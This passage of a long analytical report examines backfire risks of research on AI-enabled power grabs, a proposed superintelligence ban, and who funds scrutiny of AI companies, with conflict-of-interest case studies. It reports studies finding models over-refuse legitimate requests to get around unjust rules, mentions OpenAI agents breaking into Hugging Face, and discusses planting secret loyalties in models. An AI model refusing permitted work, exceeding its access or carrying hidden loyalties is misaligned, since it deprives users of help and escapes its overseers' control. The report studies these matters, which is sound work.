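The backfire risks that 80,000 Hours warns about are separate from the pre-emption objection, on which even a successful effort might do harm.

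One way research on these risks can backfire is by giving ideas to people who want power. Forethought's public report describes routes to a coup, though mostly in general terms that a capable plotter could work out. Martorell and colleagues acknowledge that their experimental findings could help users choose the framing most likely to get assistance, but they decided to publish because developers can't correct weaknesses they haven't measured. That seems reasonable for general results, but less so for detailed instructions on hiding a loyalty in a model, since a coup is harder to reverse than a model is to fix.

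Warnings could also start a scramble for power between people who don't especially want to rule. Suppose two leaders each value peaceful coexistence at 10, seizing power alone at 9, a struggle in which both try at 4, and defeat by the other at 0. Let *q* be the chance that the rival will try. Holding back has an expected value of 10(1 − *q*), and trying has an expected value of 9(1 − *q*) + 4*q*, so holding back is better only while *q* is below 20%. If alarming publicity raises each leader's estimate of *q* from 10% to 25%, both will try to seize power, although both would have preferred that neither did. Helping rivals check on each other is therefore more useful than issuing general warnings about what rivals might do.

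A third danger is that policies may restrain companies by strengthening governments. Banerjee and Aarne's proposals rely heavily on the US government, including its intelligence agencies, which would test the security of AI companies. These tests might stop a company executive from tampering with a model, but they would also show officials where the company's defences are weak. To avoid this problem, Forethought proposes giving technical expertise to the legislature as well as the executive branch.

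AI that follows the law could have a similar drawback, because laws can be unjust. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that models from seven families refused 75% of requests to get around unjust, absurd or illegitimate rules. In a newsletter, the *Blind Refusal* team adds that models are also too deferential when users want to resist authoritarian measures. Models could therefore help protect an elected government from a coup and then help the plotters keep order if the coup succeeded.

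Some restrictions already follow the interests of particular states. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested ten models and found that Chinese ones refused otherwise identical political requests much more often when the requests concerned China. Those models were also more likely to refuse to help organise people than to help express an opinion, even when the aim was to support the government peacefully. The experiments don't establish that regulation caused this. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* found that ten commercial models were more than twice as likely to refuse to criticise repressive leaders and governments. A rule that models follow the law would need exceptions for laws that abolish elections or basic rights, and developers would have to decide who judges when an exception applies.

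### A ban on superintelligence

One reader of Hadshar's announcement objected that 80,000 Hours had left out the best option, a ban on superintelligence until people know how to make it safe. A ban would address both dangers, because if nobody builds superintelligence, nobody can use it to seize power and it can't seize power itself.

Hadshar replied that power might become dangerously concentrated without superintelligence. A ban might then have to cover artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can, and so halt AI development fairly soon. The reader thought this changed little, because AI at that level could quickly improve itself into superintelligence, so any workable ban would have to stop artificial general intelligence too. Hadshar's point makes a ban more burdensome and harder to pass, but it isn't a reason to leave it off the list.

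Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project to delay superintelligence until 2040. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without falling behind. The plan depends on both governments being able to check each other's compliance, and on neither having a large secret project.

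Any ban also needs an enforcer. Another commenter argued that preventing the spread of superintelligence would require a lot of power, and more as training became cheaper. Companies are poorly placed to enforce a ban. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself, pointing out that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. Governments could inspect data centres, but a ban that exempted their own military research would leave a few officials in control of the strongest systems.

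## Financial records: who pays for scrutiny of AI companies

Many proposed safeguards against both risks need outsiders who are paid to test models, audit companies and publish what they find. Grant announcements and company filings show that most of the charitable money for this work now comes from a few people who invested early in Anthropic, and that Anthropic's founders and staff could soon give far more.

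### Coefficient Giving's share

Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the philanthropic money for AI safety in 2025. It gets most of its own money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, the couple have given away more than $5 billion through their foundation, Good Ventures, which has no staff and works with Coefficient.

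In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (October 2025), Coefficient Giving acknowledged that it and Good Ventures provided "a concentrated share" of the field's funding, and asked other donors to correct the two organizations' blind spots. As an example, it said it had been slow to act on the view that better AI was making technical safety research more worthwhile, and was glad that a smaller fund had already been paying for some of that work.

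Politics was another reason to want more donors. Some conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy don't suit Good Ventures, and a group working on European policy benefits from European funders. Many of Coefficient's main grantees also want only a minority of their money to come from any one source. If a group limits Coefficient to about half its budget, each dollar from another donor lets it accept roughly another dollar from Coefficient.

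*We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* says Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. To move faster, Coefficient now usually requires approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated the proposal.

Two of Coefficient's recent grants pay fairly directly for scrutiny of AI companies. Epoch AI will receive $68 million over three years, more than double what Coefficient gave it over the previous four. Redwood Research, a technical safety group, will receive more than $70 million over two years. Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

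Redwood's tax filings show how unsteady such funding can be. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article from June 2026, reports that Redwood's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. Charities often record a multi-year grant as revenue in the first year, so the fall doesn't prove that a donor withdrew. But the new grant is worth about $35 million a year, 12 times what Redwood spent in 2024. If Redwood expands to match the grant and Coefficient later stops funding it, few other donors could replace the money.

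The newsletter's figures need checking, because it gives $336 million both as Coefficient's total for AI safety research since 2017 and as its total for all causes since 2011. The second total is far too low. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) puts Coefficient's giving since 2014 at more than $8 billion.

### Karnofsky and the early investors

Holden Karnofsky, who worked out the informal version of the three criteria, is the best-known link between Coefficient and Anthropic. He co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic in January 2025. Fortune (2025) reported the hire and noted that he had been on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021.

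That board seat came with a $30 million grant from Open Philanthropy to OpenAI in 2017. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano both worked at OpenAI at the time, advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions and had shared a house with Karnofsky. So the funder's connections to the companies are older than Anthropic, which the Amodeis and five others founded in 2021 after leaving OpenAI.

*Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that Karnofsky has influenced Coefficient's grants since joining Anthropic.

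The link through investors is less personal but involves more money. In 2021 Anthropic announced that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had led its first large funding round, which raised $124 million. Anthropic named four other investors, three of whom now pay for AI safety work, as Tallinn does.

| Investor in the 2021 round | Where their AI safety money goes | Given in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz | Coefficient Giving | $400 million |
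| Jaan Tallinn | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million |
| Center for Emerging Risk Research | Its own grants, under the name Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million |
| Eric Schmidt, former head of Google | Schmidt Sciences | $10 million |

The $400 million is an outside estimate; Coefficient's own figure is $351 million. By either figure, these four sources supplied more than four-fifths of what philanthropists gave to AI safety that year.

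The overlap has an innocent explanation. Few rich people took the dangers of advanced AI seriously in 2021, so it isn't surprising that the same people backed both safety charities and a new company that promised to be careful. But the overlap leaves the field with hardly any large donors who have never had a stake in Anthropic.

Moskovitz and Tuna may no longer profit personally from Anthropic. Their spokesperson said they moved their shares into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid personal gain, but did not name the nonprofit. If it has kept the shares, it will have more to give away when Anthropic does well.

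Another early investor no longer holds any stake. Anthropic lists Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, as leader of its next funding round. FTX invested $500 million before it collapsed, and Fortune reports that a 2024 sale of its stake raised $884 million to repay customers.

*Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Tallinn is also the main funder of SaferAI, which scores AI developers on their safety practices, and that an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board.

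### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has an internal check, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the company's directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trust as an independent body of "financially disinterested trustees".

Several of the people who have served on it come from effective altruism or from charities close to it. In early 2025 the trustees were:

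- Zach Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism
- Neil Buddy Shah, head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative and a former managing director of GiveWell
- Kanika Bahl, head of Evidence Action, a charity that GiveWell has long funded

Christiano was one of the first five trustees. The membership has changed since early 2025. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the trust had five seats, one of them vacant, when the company listed its shares. Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote for one-year terms, which can be renewed without limit.

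A trustee can own no shares in Anthropic and still run a charity that hopes for gifts from people who do. Of these trustees, only Christiano worked on AI for a living, so their charities are unlikely to be auditing Anthropic. These ties to possible donors matter more for the trust's independence from the founders than for outside scrutiny of the company.

The trust also has limited power over the founders. It elects four of the seven directors, and the founders control the other three seats. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

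### What the founders and staff could give

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after the company sold them at $83 each. Anthropic (2026) announced that the offering and a private sale to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, together raised about $119.5 billion. Nearly all of that went to the company, which needs it mainly for computing. The money for charity would come from shares that the founders, the staff and the company already hold.

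Fortune (2026) confirmed in June that all seven Anthropic co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. AsiaOne values the pledge at $112 billion, based on a price of $83 a share, which is consistent with other published figures. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) counts 13.4 billion shares, worth about $1.11 trillion at that price. Forbes had estimated that each founder owned 1.8% of the company, or 12.6% for all seven. That stake would be worth $140 billion, and 80% of it is $112 billion.

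The pledge's value moves with the share price. It was worth about $150 billion when the shares opened at $111.50, and less than $120 billion by the end of the next day. At the offer price, each founder would keep around $4 billion after giving away everything they promised.

For someone worried about concentrated power, the founders' control of the company matters at least as much as their wealth, and giving the wealth away need not reduce that control. They jointly hold a single special share that carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote and has no claim on profits. That vote doesn't come from the shares they have pledged, so in principle they could donate most of their wealth and still outvote all other shareholders combined.

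Anthropic also plans to give as a company. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, if stockholders approve. Those shares would be worth about $56 billion at the offer price, based on MarketWatch's share count. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises 50% above a baseline, so three rises could bring the fund's share to 11%. But the fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so putting shares into it is closer to setting money aside than to giving it away. Anthropic says the fund might make large donations to charities or directly pay groups of people, such as workers harmed by AI.

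Employees are the third source. Anthropic matches the shares they donate with non-voting shares of its own. In *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, Weinberg presents the company's charitable plans as a cost to its other investors.

Staff can't yet sell or donate most of their shares. Under the terms of the listing, directors, officers, employees and consultants other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day, worth about $26 billion at the offer price. More shares become available in stages from 15 December, but many employees can't sell or donate most of theirs until spring 2027. Some already have cash because Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares in February 2026.

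The amounts in the headlines are therefore at very different stages.

| Money | Approximate size | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Co-founders' pledge | $112 billion | Promised |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $56 billion | Set aside within the company, if stockholders approve |
| Employees' gifts and the company's match | Unknown | Some given, with most shares still locked up |
| Moskovitz and Tuna's Anthropic shares | Undisclosed | Transferred to a nonprofit |
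| Coefficient's AI safety grants for 2026 | Over $1 billion | Mostly committed, with payment over several years |

Even after a donor transfers shares, the money may not reach a charity for years. Anthropic works with companies such as Daffy that run donor-advised funds. A donor puts shares into one of these accounts, gets the tax benefit immediately, and recommends grants later.

The tax rules favour gifts of shares over gifts of cash. UCLA Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Tax-Exempt IPO Move to Stoke Congress’ Ire* explains that founders who donate shares can deduct the shares' full market value from their income and never pay tax on the gain. Some members of Congress object to the lost revenue. Taxpayers would in effect cover part of the cost of these gifts, while the donors choose who receives them.

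Nobody knows how much will go to AI safety. The founders have not named recipients, and many employees may prefer global health or animal welfare. But a small share would be enough to transform the field. One per cent of the founders' pledge is $1.1 billion, about twice what all philanthropists gave to AI safety in 2025, and 280 times the Future of Life Institute's round of grants on concentrated power. Researchers who study concentrated power would have an especially direct conflict of interest if they took this money, since the people in charge of a leading AI company are among those they study.

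### Rules for accepting money

In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the dangers of its models. Karnofsky led the revision. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that the new version recommends independent reviews of large AI companies' safety claims and requires the reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic.

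Karnofsky acknowledged on LessWrong that many of Anthropic's employees are socially part of the AI safety community, and that they "could be a major source of donations" to the nonprofits that might act as reviewers. Many of the qualified reviewers may therefore be charities that Anthropic's staff want to support.

Those charities have very different rules. Transformer asked several of them about their rules in March 2026, and *Who Funds the Watchdogs* looked at SaferAI a few months later.

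| Group | What it does | Rule on money from AI companies or their staff |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Tests models for dangerous abilities | Refuses money from AI companies, their executives, and people it works with directly on major risk decisions |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Funds and publishes reporting on AI | Refuses money from frontier AI companies and, for now, from their employees |
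| Epoch AI | Measures AI progress | Accepts money from large AI companies |
| Center for AI Safety, FAR AI, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Research and advocacy | No published policy on gifts from company employees |
| SaferAI | Grades companies' safety practices | No published policy on disclosing conflicts of interest |

METR says it is usually stricter than its rule requires and has turned down donations to protect its impartiality. The rule itself would still let it take money from an ordinary engineer at Anthropic who has nothing to do with METR's work. Tarbell's rule forbids such donations. Tarbell also publishes Transformer, which depends mainly on Coefficient for funding and says so in the article.

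When a group has no published policy, outsiders can't tell whether it takes such money or has a private rule. Transformer doubts that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a strong critic of the AI companies, will receive much from Anthropic's staff anyway.

Donation matching makes the rules harder to apply. Suppose an employee gives METR $100,000 in shares and Anthropic adds the same amount (a hypothetical matching rate). Half of the total would come from Anthropic, so METR would have to refuse at least that half. A charity that keeps donated shares would also have a financial interest in Anthropic until it sold them, and Anthropic's own policy forbids reviewers from having such an interest.

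Money can also pass through an intermediary. If an engineer gives $1 million to a fund at Coefficient, and the fund later supports a group that tests Anthropic's models, the group may not know who originally gave the money. None of the rules in the table clearly covers this. Such cases could soon become common, because Coefficient invites donors who want to give more than $250,000 a year and already advises over 20 donors who fund AI safety.

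A reviewer that takes no company money can still depend on a company. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* points out that METR tests unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic only because the companies allow it, and no law obliges them to continue. Government institutes have public budgets, but public funding is not always separate from private donors. The US National Science Foundation, for example, ran a $10.9 million AI safety programme in partnership with Open Philanthropy.

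### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI's main charitable money is already held by an institution, the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI and appoints the company's directors. The foundation gave nothing to AI safety in 2025. By the summer of 2026 it had announced $130 million in grants across all its causes and planned to give $1 billion over the year. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the foundation's team responsible for AI safety and related risks.

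This arrangement is simpler than Anthropic's network of founders, staff and friendly donors, and the conflict of interest is easier to see. A group that takes a grant to test OpenAI's models is taking money from the company's controlling owner, whose wealth depends on OpenAI's success. The foundation could reduce the conflict by letting people with no ties to OpenAI choose the grants, or by paying for scrutiny of OpenAI only through a fund it doesn't control.

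OpenAI's founders have also pledged to donate large amounts of stock once the company goes public. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* expects Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main channels for donations from the new AI fortunes. It cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, made before Anthropic went public, that the Anthropic and OpenAI listings would create $370 billion in new charitable assets. If most of the money goes through those two channels, there could be many more donors but still only a small number of people choosing the grants.

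### Money in politics

AI companies and their leaders on both sides of the argument over regulation also spend money on elections. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who support AI safety laws, including Valerie Foushee, a member of Congress, and Alex Bores, a New York state legislator. By March 2026, Anthropic's employees had given another $401,250 to campaigns supporting Bores, Foushee and two state legislators in California and Colorado.

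Leading the Future, a political group launched in August 2025, opposes Bores and wants lighter regulation. It began with commitments of more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. Meta has set up its own political committees to help candidates friendly to the industry. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* says that $175 million in political spending helped defeat state AI laws, but it gives no source. Leading the Future's initial commitments alone were at least five times Anthropic's $20 million.

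Anthropic says that none of the shares in its Public Benefit Fund will be used for lobbying or political giving in any country. The promise doesn't cover the company's other money or its founders' personal wealth. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action before the fund existed.

Political spending by AI companies, whether for or against regulation, makes candidates more dependent on the industry. Anthropic's spending may help pass laws against dangerous models, which would reduce the risk of AI takeover. But legislatures are also supposed to restrain AI companies that grow too powerful, and a legislator who won office with one company's support may find it harder to vote for limits on that company.

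## Case reports and sponsorship studies: whether funding weakens scrutiny

Many of the people who pay for scrutiny of AI companies have owned shares in one. That is a conflict of interest, but it doesn't show that anyone has softened a finding or dropped a project. The evidence that money has such effects comes from a few disputed cases in AI and much more research on company-funded medical studies.

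### Four ways money could matter

Funders may pick groups that already agree with them, even if they never pressure anyone. A donor who thinks careful companies should build advanced AI will probably see more promise in a team that tests models than in one that wants to shut those companies down.

Grant recipients may censor themselves. In 2021, after writing a critique of how researchers study existential risk, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp said that some senior scholars had tried to stop them from publishing it, fearing that criticism of leading effective altruists would cost the field its grants. Cremer and Kemp didn't know whether the fear was justified, but even a baseless fear could keep people quiet.

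Funders may shape research agendas. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* describes a job advertisement from May 2026 in which Coefficient Giving said it was moving towards "strategy-driven creation of new grantees". It planned to look for gaps in the field and recruit people to start organisations to fill them, and one new employee would direct over $30 million in the first year. The founder of Coordinal Research, whose request for $1 million Coefficient declined, complained of "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". The founder isn't a neutral judge, but the advertisement is Coefficient's own account of its plans.

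Finally, staff may hope for a job at an AI company, which gives them a reason to be polite about the company even if their charity refuses its money. People do make such moves, as Karnofsky did when he went from the field's largest funder to Anthropic.

*Who Funds the Watchdogs* also summarises a March 2026 essay that combines several of these mechanisms into a cycle. Effective altruism sends talented people to AI companies, the companies make them rich, and they give money to the groups that evaluate those companies. Without anyone planning it, groups whose work suits the companies grow, while those whose conclusions imply limits on the companies struggle. On this view, dependence on donors weakens a group's capacity to criticise them, even if everyone is honest and the group has never had anything damaging to report.

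That seems right as a description of a conflict of interest, but it is hard to refute as a claim about effects, because its supporters can always say that a group that criticises its donors hasn't been captured yet. The essay does propose testing whether groups that recommend binding limits on AI companies grow more slowly than the rest of the field over the next five years.

Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that money for independent scrutiny now depends on the value of the companies under scrutiny. A charity that persuaded governments to halt the most profitable AI work could therefore reduce its own future income. Donors can remove this dependence by selling their shares early, but most of Anthropic's staff can't yet sell.

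Funding could also make groups too alarmed about AI. Crozier (2026) raises this concern in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, objecting that allies of Anthropic back organisations that warn the public about AI. Funding could weaken scrutiny in some groups and cause excessive alarm in others. A single group could also exaggerate the danger from AI in general while criticising Anthropic too little.

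### What company money does in medicine

Medical researchers have studied sponsorship for decades and, unlike AI researchers, have a large number of studies with and without company money to compare. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that made this comparison for drugs and medical devices. In the table, a ratio of 1 means no difference between the two groups.

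| Outcome | Ratio, company-sponsored to other studies | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product found effective | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusion favours the product | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | 29 |
| Findings on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 | 6 |
| Adequate blinding | 1.25 | 1.05–1.50 | 13 |

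If 50 of 100 independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 67 of 100 sponsored ones would. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence as low quality for the effect on conclusions and moderate quality for the effect on results. The four papers on harms are too few to show anything.

The sponsored studies were better at blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who got which treatment, and did about as well as the rest on most other standard checks. But a company can influence a result without breaking any methodological rule, for example by choosing a weak rival drug for the comparison. Companies may also sponsor trials mainly of drugs they expect to work, which would produce favourable results without any bias. That explanation is less convincing for the gap between results and conclusions. *Association of funding and conclusions in randomized drug trials*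 likewise found that differences in the drugs' effects or side effects did not seem to explain why company-funded trials reached more positive conclusions.

Some of this bias should carry over to AI. Rating a company's safety policy takes more judgement than counting recovered patients, which leaves more room for generous interpretation. But a drug company often designs the trial of its own product and loses sales if the trial fails. Tallinn has no such control over a report by SaferAI, and a donor who fears AI may welcome bad news. The ratio of 1.34 is therefore a reason to expect some bias when an AI company pays for a test of its own model, but not an estimate of the bias in work that a former investor funds.

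Nobody can calculate the equivalent ratio for AI safety, because only a few organisations rate AI companies. A researcher would need about 130 studies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as that between 50% and 67%.

Research on academic AI has mostly measured how many researchers receive company money. In 2021, Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla looked at computer scientists at four leading North American universities and found that more than half of those whose funding they could trace had received some from large technology companies. A later study of 78,187 publications on natural language processing found that industry's presence among the authors grew by 180% between 2017 and 2022, and that companies also supported academics through grants and internships. These figures show that companies have many opportunities to influence academics, but not whether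 the funded academics reached different conclusions.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath, the mathematics test on which OpenAI's o3 model scored about 25%, is the closest thing in AI to a sponsored drug trial. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had paid for the test's development and had apparently told its maker, Epoch AI, not to disclose this until the day OpenAI announced o3. A contractor then complained online that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not been told about the funding. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said the contract had prevented an earlier announcement.

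Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* reports that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and can see all of them and their solutions, except the solutions to 50 that Epoch was holding back for independent tests. Epoch may test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needs OpenAI's written agreement to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch asked for permission to name OpenAI before the benchmark's launch in November 2024 and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement.

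Epoch AI says its contract did not stop it from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but it told only some of them. The contract explains why Epoch did not disclose the funding publicly, but much of the other nondisclosure was Epoch's own choice.

This is good evidence that a company's money can restrict what an evaluator discloses, but not that o3's score was false. Besiroglu said that OpenAI had promised orally not to train on the problems, which is a weak safeguard, but nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the promise. When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, Epoch disclosed OpenAI's support but did not yet explain that OpenAI owned the problems and could see most of the solutions, which readers needed to know to judge o3's 25% score.

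Epoch promised to disclose future sponsorships from the start. It has also published results unfavorable to OpenAI, such as its November 2026 finding that OpenAI's best model did worse than Anthropic's on Epoch's own tasks. A cynic could reply that Epoch's biggest known grant now comes from Coefficient Giving, whose main donor was an early investor in Anthropic. Because Epoch has financial ties to both companies, almost any ranking would please one of its funders, so the direction of a single result can't settle whether money affected it.

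### PauseAI US

PauseAI US campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI. Its director, Holly Elmore, told potential donors that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) would not fund the group "for political reasons". She later went further, alleging that the funder had turned away from the idea of a pause to serve Anthropic's interests. She dismissed Open Philanthropy's stated reasons as nonsensical.

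The allegation rests on Elmore's reading of the funder's motives, and several motives would have led to the same refusal. Grantmakers might have doubted that protests work or that a small new organisation could carry out its plans, or they might have worried about their main donors' reputation. Coefficient has said that some conservative groups with useful ideas don't suit Good Ventures, so it does turn down some work for reasons other than its likely effect. A refusal for that kind of reason would be political, but it wouldn't involve Anthropic.

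Elmore has named the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the group's other supporters. Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, is behind the second, so he has helped pay for a campaign to stop the kind of work on which Anthropic's value depends. This is strong evidence against the idea that a stake in the company decides what a donor will support, though it can't show why a different funder said no.

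### SaferAI's ratings

SaferAI, which also gets most of its money from Tallinn, has lowered Anthropic's score repeatedly. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* gives the scores as 2.2, then 1.9, then the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5.

TIME reported in July 2025 that Anthropic's score from SaferAI had fallen to 35% since the previous October. One reason was that, days before releasing its Claude 4 models, Anthropic dropped a policy commitment to have protection against insider threats in place by the release. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, called this "very bad process". Part of the fall came from SaferAI making its method more detailed. Anthropic did not immediately respond to TIME.

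In December, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies on 65 criteria and gave Anthropic 34%. The drop from 35% is too small to mean much when the scoring depends on judgement. The paper includes a quotation and the reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so readers can check for favouritism. It also reports that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification.

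A group with close ties to Anthropic has publicly criticised it on specific points more than once, which is evidence against crude censorship. But Anthropic ranked first every time, with a median of only 18% in December, and one of its researchers advises SaferAI on projects that include the rating method. Readers who suspect bias will focus on the ranking and ignore the falling score.

The best way to check SaferAI's ratings is to compare them with another rater's. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) also put Anthropic first, with 2.67 points to OpenAI's 2.31, although both received a C+. SaferAI's July ratings put the two companies only two percentage points apart. Nothing here suggests that SaferAI is unusually generous to Anthropic. However, Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, so the comparison is less independent than it looks. Both raters may also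 share Anthropic's idea of what a good safety policy contains, in which case they would favour it even without a donor's influence.

### Public breaks with Anthropic

*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune, reports that several prominent people in AI safety broke openly with Anthropic in the months around its stock market listing. Those months should have been especially quiet if money from the company's founders and staff were keeping the safety community silent. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded a group that sets safety standards for AI companies, said many researchers he knew considered Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters to demand a ban on AI systems that build more powerful AI by themselves. They included Jacob Coxon,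 who had resigned from Anthropic in September.

Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the company had tried to get AI companies to compete on safety and remained true to its vision.

These people had unusual freedom to speak, since Coxon had already left and Adler had worked for a competitor. Their criticism shows that the community tolerates open attacks on Anthropic, which should make self-censorship less common. But a researcher whose grant is up for renewal soon has less freedom, and would be unlikely to tell a reporter about a paragraph they had deleted.

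### Work that nobody funded

All these cases involve work that somebody did or at least proposed. If funding weakens scrutiny mainly by discouraging people from proposing work at all, there will be no record of the missing work.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers have 200 project ideas, 40 of which would examine the power of AI companies. Half of the people with those 40 ideas assume that funders would dislike their idea and never apply. The funders then accept a quarter of the applications to study AI companies' power and a quarter of the others.

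| | Projects on company power | Other projects |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 40 | 160 |
| Applications | 20 | 160 |
| Grants | 5 | 40 |

An auditor would find the same acceptance rate for both kinds of project and conclude that the funders weren't biased, even though projects on company power would make up 20% of the ideas and only 11% of the grants. The figures would be the same if the 20 people hadn't applied because their ideas were bad, so even a full list of applications wouldn't show why they didn't apply.

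A more useful experiment would send funders pairs of proposals that differed only in whether they targeted a company in which the funder had an interest. It would waste grantmakers' time and require some deception, but economists have used the same design to detect discrimination by employers. The experiment would reveal bias in which proposals funders choose, but not self-censorship by researchers. An anonymous survey could look for that by asking researchers which projects they had dropped and why.

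### Which of the two risks would gain

An AI company has good reasons to welcome research on misaligned models, because the findings help it fix its products and support the argument that careful companies should be the ones at the frontier. In research on whether a chief executive could plant a secret loyalty in a model, the company's own leaders are the suspects. Donors who made their money from such a company might prefer research on misalignment without asking themselves why. AI takeover would then seem better understood, easier to work on and more respectable as a concern than power concentration.

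The spending fits this explanation, since AI safety gets 5 to 140 times as much money as work on concentrated power under the more plausible definitions. But when 80,000 Hours first put AI at the top of its list in 2016, five years before Anthropic existed, it already meant mainly misalignment. The habits of a field that computer scientists and philosophers built around misalignment probably explain more of the gap than anyone's shares do.

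The ratings partly support the worry. Stelling and colleagues explain why AI companies need good safety policies by giving examples of irreversible harm, such as AI-enabled biological weapons and loss of control over autonomous systems. Companies' own policies emphasise the same dangers. A company could do well on such a list without saying what stops its leaders from misusing an obedient model. But a quarter of the assessment concerns governance, including board oversight and audits, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Anthropic also lost points in July 2025 over insider threats, which are directly relevant to secret loyalties.

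Other evidence also counts against a bias towards AI takeover risk. The Future of Life Institute and Longview Philanthropy have both held funding rounds on power concentration. 80,000 Hours, which has long received much of its money from Coefficient Giving, moved the problem almost to the top of its list, and a Coefficient grantmaker said publicly that concentrated power might be the bigger risk. A funder determined to protect AI companies would probably not have allowed all of this.

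Funding could also bias research on power concentration more subtly. Donors connected to Anthropic might be less willing to fund studies of the company itself than studies of its rivals or of presidents who seize power, particularly after its fight with the Pentagon. Rivals and presidents both deserve study, but a check for bias would need to cover whose potential power grabs the research examines, as well as how much money the topic receives.

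The three criteria offer some protection. If donors' interests had halved spending on company power, the next dollar spent there would do about twice as much good under logarithmic returns, so a donor who followed the criteria would be inclined to fund it. But an underfunded field also produces few successes. A donor who took this as a sign of low tractability, and halved that score, would exactly cancel the correction.

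### Remedies

Disclosure is the easiest remedy to carry out and to defend. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund analyse the company's revised safety policy, and a notice above their text links to GovAI's approach to conflicts of interest. Every group that rates or tests AI companies could do the same, and also list its large donors and their holdings.

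Disclosure matters even more in politics. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticises Public First Action, which passes money to three political committees but has only one publicly known donor, Anthropic. Anthropic's $20 million is earmarked so that it can't be used to influence federal elections, so the public doesn't know who paid for the rest. Transformer itself gets most of its money from Coefficient, so this is also an example of a funded publication criticising its own side.

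Researchers could measure funding bias in medical studies only because they knew who had paid for each one, but disclosure did not remove the bias. Publishing donors' names could also scare off supporters of unpopular campaigns, which tend to be the companies' harshest critics.

Pooled funding would do more to change the incentives. AI companies could be required to pay into a common fund according to their size, and managers with no stake in any of them could assign the reviewers. A reviewer who gave Anthropic a bad mark would have no reason to fear that Anthropic would hire somebody kinder next year. Blind donations go further by hiding the donor's name from the recipient, though people in such a small field might guess it. Either arrangement gives the managers a lot of influence, which would recreate the present dependence on Coefficient unless there were several funds. To limit the effect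 of their own preferences, the managers could also award some grants by lottery among applications that met a quality standard.

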